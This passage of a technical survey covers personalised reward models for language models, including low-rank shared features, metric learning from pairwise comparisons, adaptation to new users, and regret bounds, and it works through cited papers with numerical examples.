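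As in the single-reward bound, a small average error can also hide large individual ones. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, fix this problem for leaderboards of language models. Their rows are kinds of task, such as coding or creative writing, and their columns are the models being compared, so tasks take the place of users. The method splits the comparisons into three parts:

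1. The first part gives a nuclear-norm estimate, from which the algorithm extracts k coordinates for every task.
2. With these fixed, it uses the second part to refit each model's k coordinates, plugging in the first estimate for the strength of each opponent.
3. With the models' coordinates fixed, it refits each task's coordinates from the third part by ordinary logistic regression.

The result bounds the largest error of any entry in the matrix. For a fixed k, and with at least as many rows as columns, this error falls as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons per row. Every user whose margin is more than twice this error gets their best item. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the rank and that comparisons are spread roughly evenly across rows and across pairs of columns. On data from LM Arena, a public site where people compare language models,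 with ten task categories and thirty models, Li and colleagues' method identified the top models more reliably than separate fits did when comparisons were scarce.

A matrix method can't score a response that nobody has compared, and that includes almost every response a chatbot gives. Park and colleagues' model can score such responses because it computes the shared features from the text.

### Sharing inside the network, or through traits

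*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a large model by training few parameters. Low-rank adaptation leaves a d₁ × d₂ weight matrix of the network unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, of sizes d₁ × k and k × d₂. All users share the first thin matrix, and each user has their own second one. Users can then differ in how the network processes a response, as well as in how they weight its final features.

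Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace the user's identifier with observed traits such as age and education. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x lists the user's d_x traits (it no longer stands for the prompt) and Θ is a d_x × d matrix of rank k. This is a shared-features model whose user weights are a linear function of the traits. For 1,000 users, k = 8, 20 traits, d = 4,096 and one adapted network matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, the parameters are:

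| Structure | Shared | For each user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear rewards | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 |
| Shared features | 32,768 | 8 | 40,768 |
| Separate low-rank adaptation | 0 | 65,536 | 65,536,000 |
| Shared low-rank adaptation | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,800,768 |
| Observed traits | 32,928 | 0 | 32,928 |

When the network matrix is square, sharing one of the thin matrices saves at most half of the parameters. The regret bound of Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore contains a term k·d₂/n for each user, compared with k/n for shared features. Reducing the square root of k·d₂/n to 0.1 would take over three million answers per user. They also state that the number of answers needed for a regret of ε grows with 1/ε, but their bound is a square root, which implies 1/ε².

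The theorem on recovering the shared matrix lists only smoothness conditions on how the reward depends on the network's parameters. These can't be sufficient, because a reward that did not depend on some of the parameters would satisfy them, and no preference data could then identify those parameters. The result needs some further condition on how the parameters affect choices.

In their experiment, the five most active annotators of a dataset of Reddit summaries each contributed 5,373 training comparisons. With Llama 3 8B, the best variant of the method predicted 74.7% of held-out choices, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.9% and 66.1%. The advantage is modest, and it is somewhat uncertain because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, based on 6,190 test comparisons, and a different one of their three variants did best on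 each model.

Observed traits remove the per-user term. Lee, Sun and Liu bound the regret, averaged over the population, by a coverage factor times √((d_x + d)k/T), where T is the total number of answers. Without the rank constraint, the bound is √(d_x·d/T). The model can estimate a new user's reward from traits alone. But two users with the same traits, such as age and education, always get the same reward, however many questions they answer. If the traits are a list of user identifiers, then d_x = N and the parameter count is 40,768 again.

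The theorem requires a starting estimate close to the true Θ. Lee, Sun and Liu suggest getting one by maximum likelihood without the rank constraint, but this may need about as much data as the constraint is meant to save. The theorem also requires traits and compared responses to vary enough in combination. They do if they are independent and each varies in every direction, but they may not be independent when people write their own prompts.

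Their main test used PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt. The researchers used the ten scores as response features, drew user traits at random and constructed a low-rank Θ. Their method had lower regret than unconstrained estimates and stayed stable when they added irrelevant features. Because they built Θ to have low rank, the test provides no evidence that people's tastes have low rank.

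### The wrong number of features

If k is too small, the model can't represent some users' rewards, however much data it has. Suppose nine users in ten have Ana's reward, one in ten has Ben's, and the model allows a single shared feature. In a least-squares fit, the feature is almost identical to Ana's reward. The model's closest approximation to Ben's reward is −0.56 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.53 for C. It therefore gives Ben the formula instead of the worked example, and he loses 1 unit of reward however many questions he answers. The average error is small because most users are like Ana.

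The bound for shared low-rank adaptation includes this bias in two terms. One depends on the average squared size, across all users, of the part that k directions miss, and the other depends on the part they miss for the particular user. The bound uses the fourth root of that average, so keeping the first term's contribution near 0.1 requires an average no larger than 0.0001, even before the bound divides by the strength of the weakest shared direction.

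If k is too large, each user has more weights to learn, and the extra directions contain little besides noise. The smallest eigenvalue in the diversity assumption then approaches zero, so the guarantees fail, although predictions for existing users may get only slightly worse.

Park and colleagues take a large value of this eigenvalue as a sign that users are diverse, while Liu, Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that they are similar. The two readings are compatible, because a large value means that users differ a lot within the k shared directions and, since the total size of the weights is bounded, have little room to differ outside them.

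Lee, Sun and Liu choose the rank k with an information criterion, as Nguyen and Zhang do. In their simulations, the criterion selected the true rank more reliably as the data grew. The simulated preferences had an exact rank, but real preferences more likely have a few strong directions followed by many weak ones, in which case the best k increases with the amount of data.

### Nonlinear features

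The theorem of Park and colleagues allows nonlinear features, but S then measures the size of a class of neural networks. Counting parameters gives a useless bound, because retraining 30% of an 8-billion-parameter model involves 2.4 billion parameters, and there are only 26,865 training comparisons from the five Reddit annotators. Measures based on the size of the network's weights can be smaller, but Park and colleagues don't calculate one for their experiments.

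The experiments tested both kinds of features on the same five annotators. The linear version kept the whole language model frozen and trained only a final layer for each annotator. The nonlinear version froze only the first 70% of the layers and predicted held-out choices better. This suggests that the frozen model's final features miss something that matters for judging summaries. The comparison doesn't test whether people share a small number of features, because five rewards can always be expressed with five features. It also doesn't test the full algorithm, because the experiments left out the pessimistic step.

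### Unequal amounts of data

Park and colleagues assume that every user gives n answers. They remark that the results extend to unequal numbers but don't state the resulting bound. The term for a user's own weights presumably becomes k/n_i, where n_i is that user's number of answers, so using the average number of answers can understate the error. Suppose k = 8 and half of 1,000 users give 10 answers each, while the other half give 1,990 each. Using the average of 1,000 answers gives a squared error of 8/1,000 = 0.008. Using each user's own number gives 0.8 for the first half and 0.004 for the second, which average to about 0.4, or about 50 times 0.008.

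Inequality also affects which features the model learns. In this example, the less active half supplies 5,000 of the million answers. If a feature matters only to them, 0.5% of the data carries information about it, even though half of the users care about it. The diversity assumption counts users equally, so it would not account for this imbalance. A developer could give every user the same total weight in the likelihood, but each answer from a less active user, including its noise, would then count 199 times as much as one from an active user.

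The matrix results don't cover this case either, since they assume that comparisons are spread almost evenly over the rows. Lee, Sun and Liu did simulate unequal data, but only by comparing some pairs of responses more often than others. Every method got worse as more of the comparisons involved the same two responses, but the low-rank method still had the lowest regret. With eight shared features, fewer than eight answers from a user can't determine all of that user's weights, even if the features are known exactly.

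## Few answers per user and users not seen before

A thousand users who each answer two questions give as many answers in total as twenty users who each answer a hundred. The larger group covers more of the population's range of tastes, but each user's two answers reveal very little about that user's own tastes. Whether the extra users make up for this depends on what the users have in common. The clearest case is the ideal-point model, in which all users judge the similarity of two responses in the same way.

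### Ideal points and a shared distance

In the ideal-point model, each user has an ideal response and prefers whichever of two responses is closer to it. A response is a vector x of d known features, such as length and formality, and the user's ideal is a vector u in the same space. The squared distance between them is (x − u)ᵀM(x − u), where M is a symmetric d × d matrix that all users share. Its diagonal entries determine how much each feature counts, and its off-diagonal entries describe how features interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, introduced a method for learning one user's ideal point and M together. They illustrate feature interactions with a shoe buyer whose preferred material changes with the price.

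If a user's reward is minus the squared distance, multiplying out gives

r(x) = −xᵀMx + v · x + constant, with v = 2Mu.

Choices don't reveal the constant. The first term is the same for everyone, so this is a shared-features model in which one feature, −xᵀMx, is unknown and every user gives it a weight of 1. Unlike a reward that is linear in length, this model can represent a user who likes medium-length answers best.

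### Counting answers

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to many users. It first considers exact answers, in which a user states how much higher the reward of one response is than that of another. Each answer is a linear equation in M and that user's v. M is symmetric, so it has D = d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and each of the N users adds d unknowns. The users must therefore give at least D + Nd answers in total, or d + D/N each on average. With d = 10, D = 55 and N = 100, that is 1,055 answers, or 10.55 per user. A single user would have to give at least 65.

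Canal and colleagues warn that this count is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose all 100 users answer the same 11 questions, giving 1,100 answers. Each user's first ten answers are only enough to determine that user's v for a given M. The eleventh adds one equation about M, but it is the same equation for every user, so the developer has one equation for 55 unknowns. Further necessary conditions rule out this case, such as the requirement that the questions involve at least D + d + 1 = 66 different responses. But a counterexample in the paper shows that even a dataset that meets all these conditions may not have a unique solution.

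Canal and colleagues also give a sufficient condition. Each user answers d questions to locate their ideal point, and together the users answer D more to determine the distance. The questions must have an order in which, after any one user's own d questions, each of the D shared questions includes a response that has not yet appeared. If the features come from a continuous distribution, the solution is then unique with probability 1. One such scheme uses the minimum number of answers and responses. They conjecture that random questions also work for several users, but prove this only for one.

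With binary answers, the excess loss is at most of order √((d² + Nd)/T), ignoring logarithms, where T is the total number of answers. The number of answers needed per user again scales as d + d²/N. The guarantee for recovering M is weaker, because the bound on its squared error falls only as 1/√T. Halving the bound on the unsquared error therefore takes 16 times as many answers.

With raw language-model features of dimension d = 4,096, every user would have to give at least 4,096 answers, which is too many. If M has a low rank r, the number per user falls to order r + dr/N, but the proof requires order d² users, or nearly 17 million here. Canal and colleagues believe that order d would be enough.

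On 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, each described by three features, a shared learned distance predicted choices much better than the standard colour distance. With fewer than 20 answers per person, the shared distance also did slightly better than a separate distance for each person. With many answers the separate distances did better, so people evidently don't share exactly the same distance.

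### Too few answers to learn the distance

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) showed in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, in general, the distance is not identifiable when each user answers too few questions to locate their ideal point. If each user gives d or fewer exact answers, the answers reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many users.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose length is the only feature, so M is a single number, and a user says that two sentences are better than four by exactly 4 units of reward. Many combinations of M and ideal length fit this answer, including these:

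| M | Ideal length | Two sentences beat four by | Four sentences beat six by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |

A second answer from the same user would resolve the ambiguity. Another user's first answer doesn't help, because it adds another unknown ideal length.

The general proof works the same way. For any other distance matrix M′, we look for a v′ that reproduces a user's answers under M′. Each answer gives one equation in the d entries of v′. If the feature differences in these comparisons are linearly independent, d or fewer equations have a solution. When a user compares A with B, B with C and A with C, the differences are dependent, but the third answer follows from the other two and adds no constraint. One user's v′ doesn't restrict anyone else's, so M′ fits the answers of any number of users. The argument applies to almost every finite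 set of responses. Noisy binary answers give no more information about the distance matrix, since their probabilities depend only on the same reward differences.

With ten features, 55 users who give eleven exact answers each can determine M, but if users give only ten each, even a million of them reveal nothing about it. The same argument applies to the shared features of the previous section. If each user gives only k exact answers, almost any k features can fit the answers.

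However, the theorem allows a user's ideal point to depend on which questions that user received. Suppose everyone's ideal length is 2 sentences and M is 1. A developer asks half the users to compare lengths of 2 and 4, and the other half to compare 4 and 6. Users in the first half answer 4, and those in the second answer 12. If M were 2, these answers would require an ideal length of 2.5 in the first half and 3.5 in the second. But if the developer assigned the questions at random, the two halves should have the same average ideal length, so M cannot be 2. In general, random assignment makes the average answer to each pair a linear equation in M and the average v. With enough different pairs, one exact answer per user then identifies M. The claim that infinitely many users reveal nothing therefore holds only when the developer can assume nothing about how ideal points relate to questions.

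### Responses in low-dimensional groups

Wang and colleagues avoid the threshold in a different way, which works if the responses fall into groups, such as product categories, that each lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose one group's subspace has dimension r. A user's ideal point may lie outside it, but some point inside it would always produce the same answers about this group. The problem then has r dimensions instead of d, so r + 1 exact answers per user are enough to learn the distance within the group.

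The last step is to combine the groups. Suppose the entries of M are a for length, c for formality and b for their interaction. Responses that vary only in length determine a, and those that vary only in formality determine c. Responses with equal amounts of both determine a + 2b + c, from which b follows. With ten features and one-dimensional groups, this requires at least 55 groups but only two answers per user. Wang and colleagues prove that the method works exactly when the responses within each group vary enough and the groups together cover all the entries of M.

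This identifies the shared distance but not each user's full ideal point. A user's answers to two questions about one group give no information about most of the other directions. The developer can rank the responses in that group for this user, and the learned distance will help with users who later answer more questions.

With binary answers, the bound for one group on the squared error in the distance tends to order √(r/n), rather than zero, as the number of users grows, where n is the number of answers per user. The error itself can also persist. Suppose every user answers the two length questions from the table with a binary choice, and maximum likelihood fits M together with an unrestricted ideal length for each user. The estimate of M then converges to twice its true value as the number of users grows. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. M is still identifiable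 here, because among users who choose the shorter response in exactly one of the two questions, the odds that they do so in the second are e^(8M), whatever their ideal lengths.

In simulations with ten features and 80 one-dimensional groups, Wang and colleagues recovered the distance fairly well from two binary answers per user, and more accurately with more answers. The method also worked when responses lay slightly outside their subspaces. However, the learner was given each response's group, and the method has not yet been tested on real embeddings and human choices.

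### What the training users must cover

For a user who joins after training, the developer can keep the shared features fixed and estimate only that user's k weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem, unlike the joint estimation of features and weights for the training users. It can work only if every feature the new user cares about could be learned from the training users.

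Suppose the true features are brevity and warmth, and three training users have the weights (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). None of them cares about warmth, so replacing it with any other function leaves the probabilities of their answers unchanged, and the model can fit those answers without learning warmth. A new user with weights (0, 2) cares only about warmth. Adjusting the weight on brevity can't reproduce this user's preferences, however many questions they answer.

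The condition requires the training users' weight vectors to span all k directions, which is weaker than requiring users to differ on every feature. Suppose three users have weights (2, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) on brevity and warmth. They all like warmth equally, but subtracting the second user's reward from the first's gives brevity, and subtracting brevity from the second user's reward gives warmth. The model can then represent a new user who dislikes warmth. If all three users had weights (1, 1), the model could learn only the sum of the two features.

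Spanning is enough for identification, but weak coverage makes estimates noisy. Suppose every training user puts a weight of only 0.1 on warmth. For a new user with a weight of 2, warmth's contribution must be scaled up by 20, and its estimation error grows by the same factor. Kang relies on a related diversity condition for a claim about regret.

### More users or more answers from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study how well a reward model's loss on the training users predicts its loss on the whole population. They rescale the loss of each answer to lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed model, N training users and n answers from each, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

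(1/(3N)) · [ g + √( g² + 18gN · (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is the average variance of the loss among one user's answers, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between users. More answers per user reduce only the contribution from V_within, while more users reduce both contributions.

Suppose V_within is 0.05, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%. A developer with a budget of 10,000 answers could spend it as follows:

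| Users | Answers per user | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

With 100 users, even unlimited answers from each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042. Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest collecting each answer from a different user, but note that this may not be feasible.

This advice suits evaluating a finished model better than training a personalised one. A single answer can't determine a user's weights, and Wang and colleagues' argument implies that it may give no information about the shared features either. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to new users by treating adaptation as part of the model, but each training user must then supply the answers used for adaptation and at least one more to test the result. If adaptation takes 30 answers, the sensible minimum is 31 per user rather than one.

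A second theorem covers the model that training selects, rather than one fixed in advance. It replaces g with ln(2C/δ), where C is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate. If the candidates are unrestricted, the paper's bound on ln C is proportional to the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large. The bound is more usable for logistic regression on the joined embeddings of user, prompt and responses. But in that model the user's embedding only makes the first response more or less likely to win, whatever the two responses are, so it can't represent differences in taste.

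### Adapting reward features to new users

Barreto and colleagues propose the reward-feature model, in which a neural network computes the shared features. They replaced the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, with k outputs that serve as the features. They trained the whole network together with a weight vector for each training user.

In their main experiments, the users were simulated. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 properties of each response, from its length and share of adverbs to its share of synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user liked or disliked each property, which makes 8,192 possible users, and always chose the response with the higher total score. The prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs in the version they used. The model didn't see the 13 properties and had to learn its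 own features from the choices of 60 training users. Its accuracy for 500 new users, with 32 features, rose with the number of answers from each:

| Answers from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

A single reward for everyone reached 62.6%. With five answers or fewer per user, this generic reward did better than the user's own. With ten answers, the adapted model was about 8 points ahead of the generic one, although ten answers can't determine 32 weights. Evidently, many weight vectors that fit those ten answers make similar predictions. A developer could avoid the loss with few answers by starting from the training users' average weights and moving away from them only as answers come in.

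Fitting new weights on features from the generic reward model gave only 62.9%, which suggests that the features have to come from training that distinguishes between users. A version of Park and colleagues' nonlinear model did worse than the generic reward. Barreto and colleagues think the nonlinear model had too many parameters to fit from ten answers, but it reached only 57% with a hundred answers.

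Accuracy also rose with the number of training users, as the theory predicts, but each user supplied about the same number of answers, so more users also meant more data. With 60 users, training used some 3,200 choices per user, so the experiments don't test the advice to collect one answer from each. The model was also useful for selecting responses. When it had 30 answers from a user and chose among up to 40 candidate responses per prompt, the user preferred its choice more often than the generic model's, and this gap grew with the number of candidates.

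In a more realistic test, published reward models served as users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues first removed the examples on which these users largely agreed. In each round, they trained the reward-feature model on all but one user and adapted it to the last from 50 answers. It matched or beat the generic reward in most cases. With only seven or nine training users, however, the weights can span at most seven or nine directions, so the model in this test has little room to fit an unusual new user.

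### Inferring a reward from examples in the prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can also adapt to a new user without further fitting. In-context reward adaptation includes the user's earlier choices in the transformer's input and has it predict the next one. Barreto and colleagues tried this with two 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. With ten of a user's choices in the prompt, both predicted the simulated users' preferences no better than chance. But the prompt included instructions to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible, and no request to imitate a particular person, so the test shows little about what current models could infer if asked.

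Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) claim in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that binary choices alone can't support correct adaptation to unseen users, even with unlimited data and an expressive transformer. However, their proof covers only the case of known features and a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's main operation. This layer multiplies each past choice, coded +1 or −1, by the feature difference between the two responses, averages the products, and applies one fixed matrix to the average to estimate the user's weights.

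One matrix can't be right for everyone, because choice probabilities flatten out as preferences get stronger. If a user's reward difference on some question is 1, the average coded choice is 0.46. If the difference is 3, the average is 0.91, which is only about twice as large. A multiplier that is correct for the first user therefore gives the second a reward difference of 1.96, and the predicted probability of choosing the preferred response is 88% instead of the true 95%. With several features, the distortion can also change the ranking of responses. If the feature differences vary in every direction, different weights still produce different averages, and ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights from the same choices. The limit in the theorem therefore comes from one simple architecture rather than from binary feedback.

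Sun and colleagues propose adding response times. In the standard decision-making model they use, evidence drifts towards one option at a speed equal to the reward difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. People therefore decide faster when their preference is stronger, and the average coded choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the reward difference. Because this ratio is linear in the reward difference, one matrix can work for all users. However, the proof requires many people with the same reward to answer each question so that both averages are accurate. With that much data, the log-odds of the choices would give the reward difference without response times. Response times may still help when there are few answers, because someone with a strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so a few choices don't show how strong the preference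 is.

In the experiments, "similar" users came from the same population as the training users and "different" ones did not:

| Test | Similar users, choices only | Similar users, with times | Different users, choices only | Different users, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, linear attention | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulation, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 16 answers | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

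Response times helped in all three tests when users differed, but in the simulations they lowered accuracy when users were similar. The simulated times came from the decision model that the theory assumes. The food data came from 42 real people, but the features included each person's earlier ratings of the foods, so the model already had a good deal of information about their tastes. For long chatbot answers, response time would also depend on how quickly someone reads. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect.

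Other recent methods still adjust to each user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that reward models make poor use of past comparisons in a prompt, and instead uses those comparisons to update a small set of temporary weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps the shared features fixed and infers a distribution over the new user's weights from a few comparisons, so it can account for uncertainty in those weights. This matters because real users supply so little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a model to adapt from a few examples, reports an average of six dialogues per user in PRISM, even after removing users with fewer than six.

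### Choosing the questions

When a user answers only a few questions, choosing informative ones improves the reward estimate. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, choose questions for a single new user whose reward is linear in known features. They prove that the squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much the answers reveal about the weights in each direction. For a pairwise question with feature difference z and choice probability p, the information is p(1 − p)·zzᵀ. A question is therefore most useful when the responses' features differ a lot and the user is about equally likely to choose either response.

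Suppose there are two features, and the two responses in each question differ in only one of them, by one unit, and are equally likely to win. If a developer asks 50 questions about each feature, the variances of the two estimated weights add up to about 0.16. With 90 questions about one feature and 10 about the other, they add up to 0.44, and the developer would need about 278 questions in those proportions to bring the total back down to 0.16.

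The probability p depends on the weights that the developer is trying to learn. Schacht and colleagues replace it with 1/K for a slate of K responses, as if the user were indifferent between them. This makes the search for the best mix of questions a concave problem, so a standard algorithm finds the global optimum when the set of possible prompts is finite. But the approximation overstates the information from questions with an obvious answer, by a factor of about 38 at a reward difference of 5. Schacht and colleagues suggest an adaptive version that re-estimates the probabilities after each batch of answers.

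They tested the method on image generation, without human users. In the first test, simulated users preferred a given style, such as "sunny", and the method recovered these preferences with fewer questions than random selection. In the second, the language model GPT-4.1-mini chose among four images according to a described style. The fitted rewards predicted about 60% of its held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing. This accuracy changed little between 10 and 50 rounds, while random selection did worse with fewer rounds. Each round contains six choices, so even the shortest version required 60.

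*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses experimental design, but it selects questions from batches of candidate pairs by maximising the determinant of the information matrix. The developer can then collect a batch of answers at once instead of waiting for each answer before choosing the next question.

A developer who already has well-studied training users can instead ask questions that identify which of them a new user resembles. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) chooses the question with the highest expected information gain and updates the probability of each training user by Bayes' rule. Suppose the new user is equally likely to have Ana's reward or Ben's. Comparing A with B is expected to provide 0.30 bits of information about whose reward it is, while comparing B with C provides none, because Ana and Ben both prefer B to C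 73% of the time. The method then predicts the new user's preferences as a mixture of the training users' preferences. It needs very few answers when the new user resembles some of the training users, but if all of them prefer B to C, no mixture can represent someone who prefers C.

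## From preference loss to regret

Training minimises the preference loss, but regret depends on the response a user gets. For labelled data, three steps link the two. If the excess preference loss is small, the fitted choice probabilities are close to the true ones. Close probabilities limit the error in the learned rewards, and small reward errors limit the regret from choosing the wrong response. Each step multiplies the bound by a constant factor, and the product of these factors can be very large.

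### From loss to reward error

Suppose a user sees K responses drawn independently from the reference policy. If p lists the user's true choice probabilities and p̂ the fitted ones, the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / p̂_k),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Its average over users, prompts and slates is the excess preference loss, written ε below.

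Let E(a) be the learned centred reward of response a minus the true one. Kang shows that the divergence is exactly half the variance of E across the slate, if each response is weighted by its choice probability under some rewards between the true and the fitted ones. When all centred rewards lie within ±B, none of these weights is smaller than e^(−2B)/K. The weighted variance is therefore at least e^(−2B) times the ordinary one. On average, a random slate contains a fraction (K − 1)/K of the variance over all responses, so

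ε ≥ c · V, with c = e^(−2B) · (K − 1)/(2K),

where V is the mean squared centred reward error over users, prompts and responses from the reference policy. For pairs with B = 1, c is 0.034.

Suppose the model gives Ana centred rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and −1 for A, B and C instead of 1, 0 and −1. V is then 0.24, so the excess loss must be at least 0.008, and it is actually 0.048. Ana gets B instead of A and loses 1 unit of reward.

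For pairs (K = 2), the bound still holds if c is replaced by a sharper constant, κ. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) uses this constant, which is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all possible reward differences. Rewards within ±B can differ by up to 2B, so κ = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). At B = 1, κ is 0.105, three times as large as c.

### From reward error to regret

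Now suppose that each prompt has finitely many responses, and that the reference policy produces each of them with probability at least m. For one user and prompt, the largest squared error is then at most 1/m times the average squared error. If the learned reward ranks a response â above the best response a*, the user's regret is at most |E(a*)| + |E(â)|, which is at most twice the largest error. Averaging over users and prompts gives

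average regret ≤ 2 · √(ε/(c·m)).

With K = 2, B = 1, m = 0.1 and an excess loss of 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.034.

If every margin is at least Δmin, a wrong top choice requires an error of at least Δmin/2 on some response. The average squared error for that user and prompt is then at least m·Δmin²/4. Since the overall average is at most ε/c, this can happen for at most a share 4ε/(c·m·Δmin²) of all combinations of user and prompt. If no mistake costs more than Δmax,

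average regret ≤ 4·Δmax/(c·m·Δmin²) · ε.

With Δmin = 0.5 and Δmax = 2, this bound is 0.0095. It is proportional to the excess loss, so dividing the loss by 100 also divides this bound by 100, but divides the square-root bound by only 10. The square-root bound is tighter when the excess loss is above about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The margin bound assigns a regret of Δmax to every mistake, even though a mistake with that much regret requires an error of at least Δmax/2. Accounting for this replaces Δmax/Δmin² with 1/Δmin and lowers the bound from 0.0095 to 0.0024.

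Without a margin, the square-root dependence of regret on excess loss is unavoidable. Suppose the rewards of the two best responses differ by g, each response has reference probability m, and the model underrates the best by slightly more than g/2 and overrates the other by the same amount. Choosing the response the model rates highest then gives a regret of g. For pairs, the excess loss is at most about m·g²/8, so an excess loss of 10⁻⁶ with m = 0.1 is compatible with a regret of 0.009.

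Most real data probably fall between these cases. Two nearly identical answers make Δmin almost zero, even though confusing them adds almost no regret. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds a similar problem in bounds that convert a preference loss into ranking errors. One pair of very similar responses can make a uniform bound useless, so the paper replaces the worst pair with an average of inverse margins. The regret bound can be fixed in a similar way by assuming that, for every t, the margin is below t in at most a fraction t of cases. The average regret is then at most t² + 4ε/(c·m·t). With the best choice of t, this bound is 0.021 in the example, and it shrinks as ε^(2/3).

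### How small the loss has to be

When maximum likelihood fits k weights to n answers, the expected excess loss is about k/(2n) in large samples. With eight known features (k = 8), reaching an excess loss of 10⁻⁶ takes about four million answers from each user. With 4,000 answers, the expected excess loss is about 0.001 and the square-root bound on regret is 1.09, more than half of the largest possible regret.

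The bounds are also loose, so they are more useful for showing what regret depends on than for predicting its size. In Ana's case, any learned reward with an excess loss below 0.033 ranks A first, but the margin argument guarantees this only when the excess loss is below 0.0028.

The dependence on B is the most alarming part. The table keeps K = 2, m = 0.1 and no margin.

| B | c | Regret bound at an excess loss of 10⁻⁶ | Excess loss that keeps the bound at 0.034 |
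|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.021 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.0046 | 0.093 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.00062 | 0.25 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 0.000011 | 1.9 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The cause is again that the logistic function flattens at large reward differences. If the true difference is 0 and the model estimates 2, the excess loss on that pair is 0.43. If the true difference is 4 and the model estimates 6, the excess loss is only 0.02, because the predicted preference probability of 99.8% is close to the true 98.2%. The constant c is calculated as if every comparison were as lopsided as the reward range allows. A dataset with many close comparisons does much better than this worst case. Larger slates hardly help, since going from pairs to slates of seven raises c by a factor of only 1.7.

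The step from reward error to regret works for any source of reward estimates. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to numerical ratings, deriving regret bounds from the centred squared error. Each rating may contain an unknown shift that depends on the prompt but not on the response, as when someone rates every answer to an interesting question generously. Fitting the ratings directly can then leave an error that more data doesn't remove. Fitting the differences between ratings of the same prompt cancels the shift, but with linear rewards it can make the estimates noisier. The bounds treat the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt separately, and one error term shrinks only with more prompts, so collecting more responses to the same prompts is no substitute for adding prompts.

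### A user with 1% of the data

A small overall excess loss can hide a large error about someone who contributes little data. Suppose people with Ana's reward give 99% of the answers and Ben gives 1%. The model is exactly right about them but attributes Ana's reward to Ben. The excess loss is 0.41 on Ben's answers but only 0.004 overall. Ben gets A, his worst response, and loses 2 units.

To bound one user's regret, we have to divide ε by that user's share of the data. For a user with a 1% share, the square-root bound rises from 0.034 to 0.34 and the margin bound from 0.0095 to 0.95. The theorems still hold for average regret when users are weighted by their share of the data, but a developer who wants every user to count equally has to measure each user's loss separately.

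For comparisons like Ana's between A and B, the average loss measured over 30 answers has a standard error of about 0.08. That is precise enough to detect a large error like the one about Ben, but not an excess loss of 0.03, which is about the level at which Ana's top response can change.

### Responses that the data rarely contain

For a chatbot, m is practically zero. If each token of a 100-token answer has probability 50%, the whole answer has probability about 10⁻³⁰. Kang's own theorems avoid m by assuming a compact set of continuous reward functions. This assumption guarantees that some positive loss separates good models from bad ones, but it doesn't determine how large that loss is.

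Suppose every ordinary answer to a prompt has a true and learned reward of 0. Once in a thousand samples, the reference policy produces a strange answer with a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of +1. The strange answer appears in about 0.2% of pairs, so the excess loss is only 0.0009. But a system that searches all responses for the highest learned reward picks the strange answer every time and has a regret of 1.

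A reward model that is harmful in one system can be harmless in another that searches less thoroughly. If the system samples ten candidates and returns the one with the highest learned reward, the strange answer is among them 1% of the time. With a thousand candidates, it is among them 63% of the time.

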